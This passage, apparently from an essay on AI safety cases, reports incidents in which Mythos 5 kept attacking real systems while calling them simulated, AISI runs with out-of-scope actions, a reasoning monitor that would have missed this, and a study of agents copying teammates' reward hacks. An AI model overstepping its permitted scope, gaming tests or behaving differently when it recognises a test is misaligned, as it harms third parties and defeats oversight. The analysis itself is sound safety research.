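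In July 2026 Anthropic explained that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. If that were the whole explanation, a system with good evidence that it was in the real world should have stopped.

By September Anthropic had tested this and changed its view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the system acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, given single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge that the evidence came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the system's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote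 about its own beliefs.

The other systems responded to different cues. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research system stopped once it realized that its surroundings were real, but it kept going in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. A single model of generalization may therefore not fit even one developer's systems.

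Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. None of its hacking exercises had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. In a new test of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer systems did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped in a real network or found a reason to continue.

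Mythos 5 also misbehaved in hacking tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent), the system took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. This is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the testers had asked for hacking and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which is also a prediction about generalization.

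A monitor does not always provide independent protection. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would have caught this behaviour, but that a type of monitor that reads a system's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning described the surroundings as simulated, and the monitor accepted this, so the same error would have caused both the system's restraint and the monitor to fail.

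### Agents that see other agents cheat

In all of those incidents Claude worked alone. Many companies now deploy AI agents in teams that build on each other's work, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether this changes the agents' behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed agents to report the fault instead.

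Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them afterward still cheated.

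A developer who tested agents one at a time would miss most of this. Suppose a tenth of the agents in use see an accepted cheat and the rest see only honest work. The expected rate of cheating is

0.1 × 94% + 0.9 × 4% = 13%

and if half of them see one, it is 49 percent. Each new cheat that the system accepts can also expose more agents, so the share may grow over time.

The effect can also occur without other agents. Vaid told some single agents with an empty record that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Agents may therefore be responding to signs of what the system permits, such as a teammate's accepted cheat. A teammate's cheat also gives them a working method, which would explain why some copied rejected cheats. A safety case that covered only teams would miss the risk of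 a single agent cheating because its instructions were badly worded.

The habit of cheating carried over only partly to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI system, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The effect appeared in every OpenAI system that Vaid tried and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though its true rate of failing to report it could still be as high as 3.5 percent. This result may not extend to other settings, since Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude system copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI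 system did.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a rival model can add to the estimated risk. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If the tests resemble use and each has the same independent chance p of failure, the highest p that leaves a 5 percent chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

so p is about 0.1 percent.

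Now suppose the developer gives a weight of 5 percent to a rival model, in which the system always behaves well in tests because it recognizes them, but fails in 10 percent of real tasks. With 0.1 percent as a cautious figure for the first model, the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

The rival contributes 0.5 percentage points, about five times as much as the model that the developer thinks is almost certainly right. More tests of the same kind hardly help:

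| Tests without a failure | Failure rate if tests resemble use | Added by the rival model | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The rival keeps its weight because it predicts a clean record too.

A small number of different tests could do much more. Suppose the developer builds 50 tasks that the system cannot tell apart from real use. The rival now predicts a failure in 10 percent of them, so its chance of a clean record is

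0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

If the system passes all 50 tests, the rival model's weight falls from 5 percent to about 0.03 percent, and the model adds almost nothing to the estimated failure rate.

The developer may not know whether the disguise works. If there is a 20 percent chance that the system recognizes the disguised tasks too, the rival model's weight falls only to about 1.1 percent, and the model still adds about 0.1 percentage points. Running more of the same tasks would barely reduce these figures, so the developer should improve the disguise instead.

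As in the repository examples, the average matches neither model. In a million real tasks, the first model predicts at most about 1,000 failures, while the rival predicts 100,000.

### Writing rival models into a safety case

A safety case could handle these models much as the Yucca Mountain guidelines handled rival models of the rock. The developer would first name each model and say what result would support it:

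| Model | What the developer varies | Result that would support the model |
|---|---|---|
| Broad disposition | The kind of task, including kinds far from the training data | The failure rate stays about the same |
| Narrow habit | How closely the task resembles the training data | The failure rate rises as the resemblance falls |
| Recognition of tests | Signs that the task is a test | The failure rate changes when the signs disappear |
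| Influence of other agents | What the system sees of other agents' work | The failure rate changes with what they do |

The developer should record the predictions before running the tests and make them numerical where possible. Vaid did this by setting a range of expected results for each hypothesis in advance. Without such predictions, a developer can usually interpret the results to suit the preferred model.

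A test is more useful when the rival models predict different results. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing doubts by how much each would affect confidence in the case, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. In the example, running 50 disguised tasks would come before running another 27,000 ordinary ones.

The developer must also keep these tests out of training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations like the test makes remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview that resembles a safety case, has a section on this problem, which it calls contamination or "Goodharting". The second term comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

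The case would then report its conclusion under each model that the tests had not ruled out. In the example, this would be a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent if tests resemble use, and 10 percent if the system recognizes the tests. The Anthropic report instead called the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but higher than for previous models" (quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). That phrase is easy to understand, but readers can't tell from it whether the risk would still be very low under a different model of generalization.

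Finally, the developer would set conditions for reopening the case. WIPP's operators must apply for recertification every five years, but AI systems change too fast for a schedule like that. Specific events would work better:

- the developer changes the training method
- customers start to use the system in a new way, such as in teams of agents
- a test turns out to have differed from its description
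- the system fails in use in a way that the favoured model makes very unlikely

These conditions work only if someone is looking for the events. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a set of tests that had also been online. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

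### Whether the weights are guesswork

Nobody has a good way to choose the 5 percent weight in the example, and the result depends directly on it. A weight of 1 percent adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, and a weight of 20 percent adds 2. The 10 percent failure rate is also a guess. A developer who wants to release the system could choose both numbers to get the desired answer, and the calculation would make the choice look more scientific than it is.

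Leaving the rival out doesn't avoid the guess, because that gives it a weight of zero. The developer can also turn the question round and ask what weight would change the decision. If the highest tolerable failure rate is 1 percent, the critical weight w satisfies

(1 − w) × 0.1% + w × 10% = 1%

which gives about 9 percent. Reviewers then have to judge only whether the rival deserves more or less than that. If they think the rival's failure rate could be 50 percent, the critical weight falls to about 1.8 percent, and few people could say with confidence which side of that line the evidence supports. In that case it is more honest to report both conclusions and look for a test that separates the models.

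A developer can also make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer may be more confident in claiming that the probability of a stated harm is below some figure than in claiming that a system poses no risk of some kind. Limiting where people may use the system has a similar effect. If Vaid's results are the main worry, the developer could restrict the claim to agents that work alone under instructions like those in the tests.

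### Models missing from the list

A list of rival models will never be complete. A developer writing this kind of safety case in early 2026 might well have left out a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real, because Anthropic itself had not tested one. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

Results from use can reveal a gap in the list of models, but not if the developer only updates the weights on the models already listed. Suppose the system in the example fails twice in its first 100 real tasks. If its failure rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of two or more failures is about 0.5 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, the chance of two or fewer is about 0.2 percent. The result fits both models poorly, but it fits the first slightly better, so Bayes' theorem would reduce the rival's weight from 5 percent to about 2 percent, and the case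 would look stronger after two failures. A developer should therefore also reopen the case when a result is very unlikely under every model on the list.

An assessment could give some weight to models that nobody has thought of, as in the formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments. Groundwater modellers can start from Bredehoeft's rough rate of surprises, but nobody has counted how often a developer's model of generalization fails. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside reviewers whose explicit job is to find flaws in the safety case. They may notice an assumption that everyone at the company shares, if the developer gives them enough access to test it.
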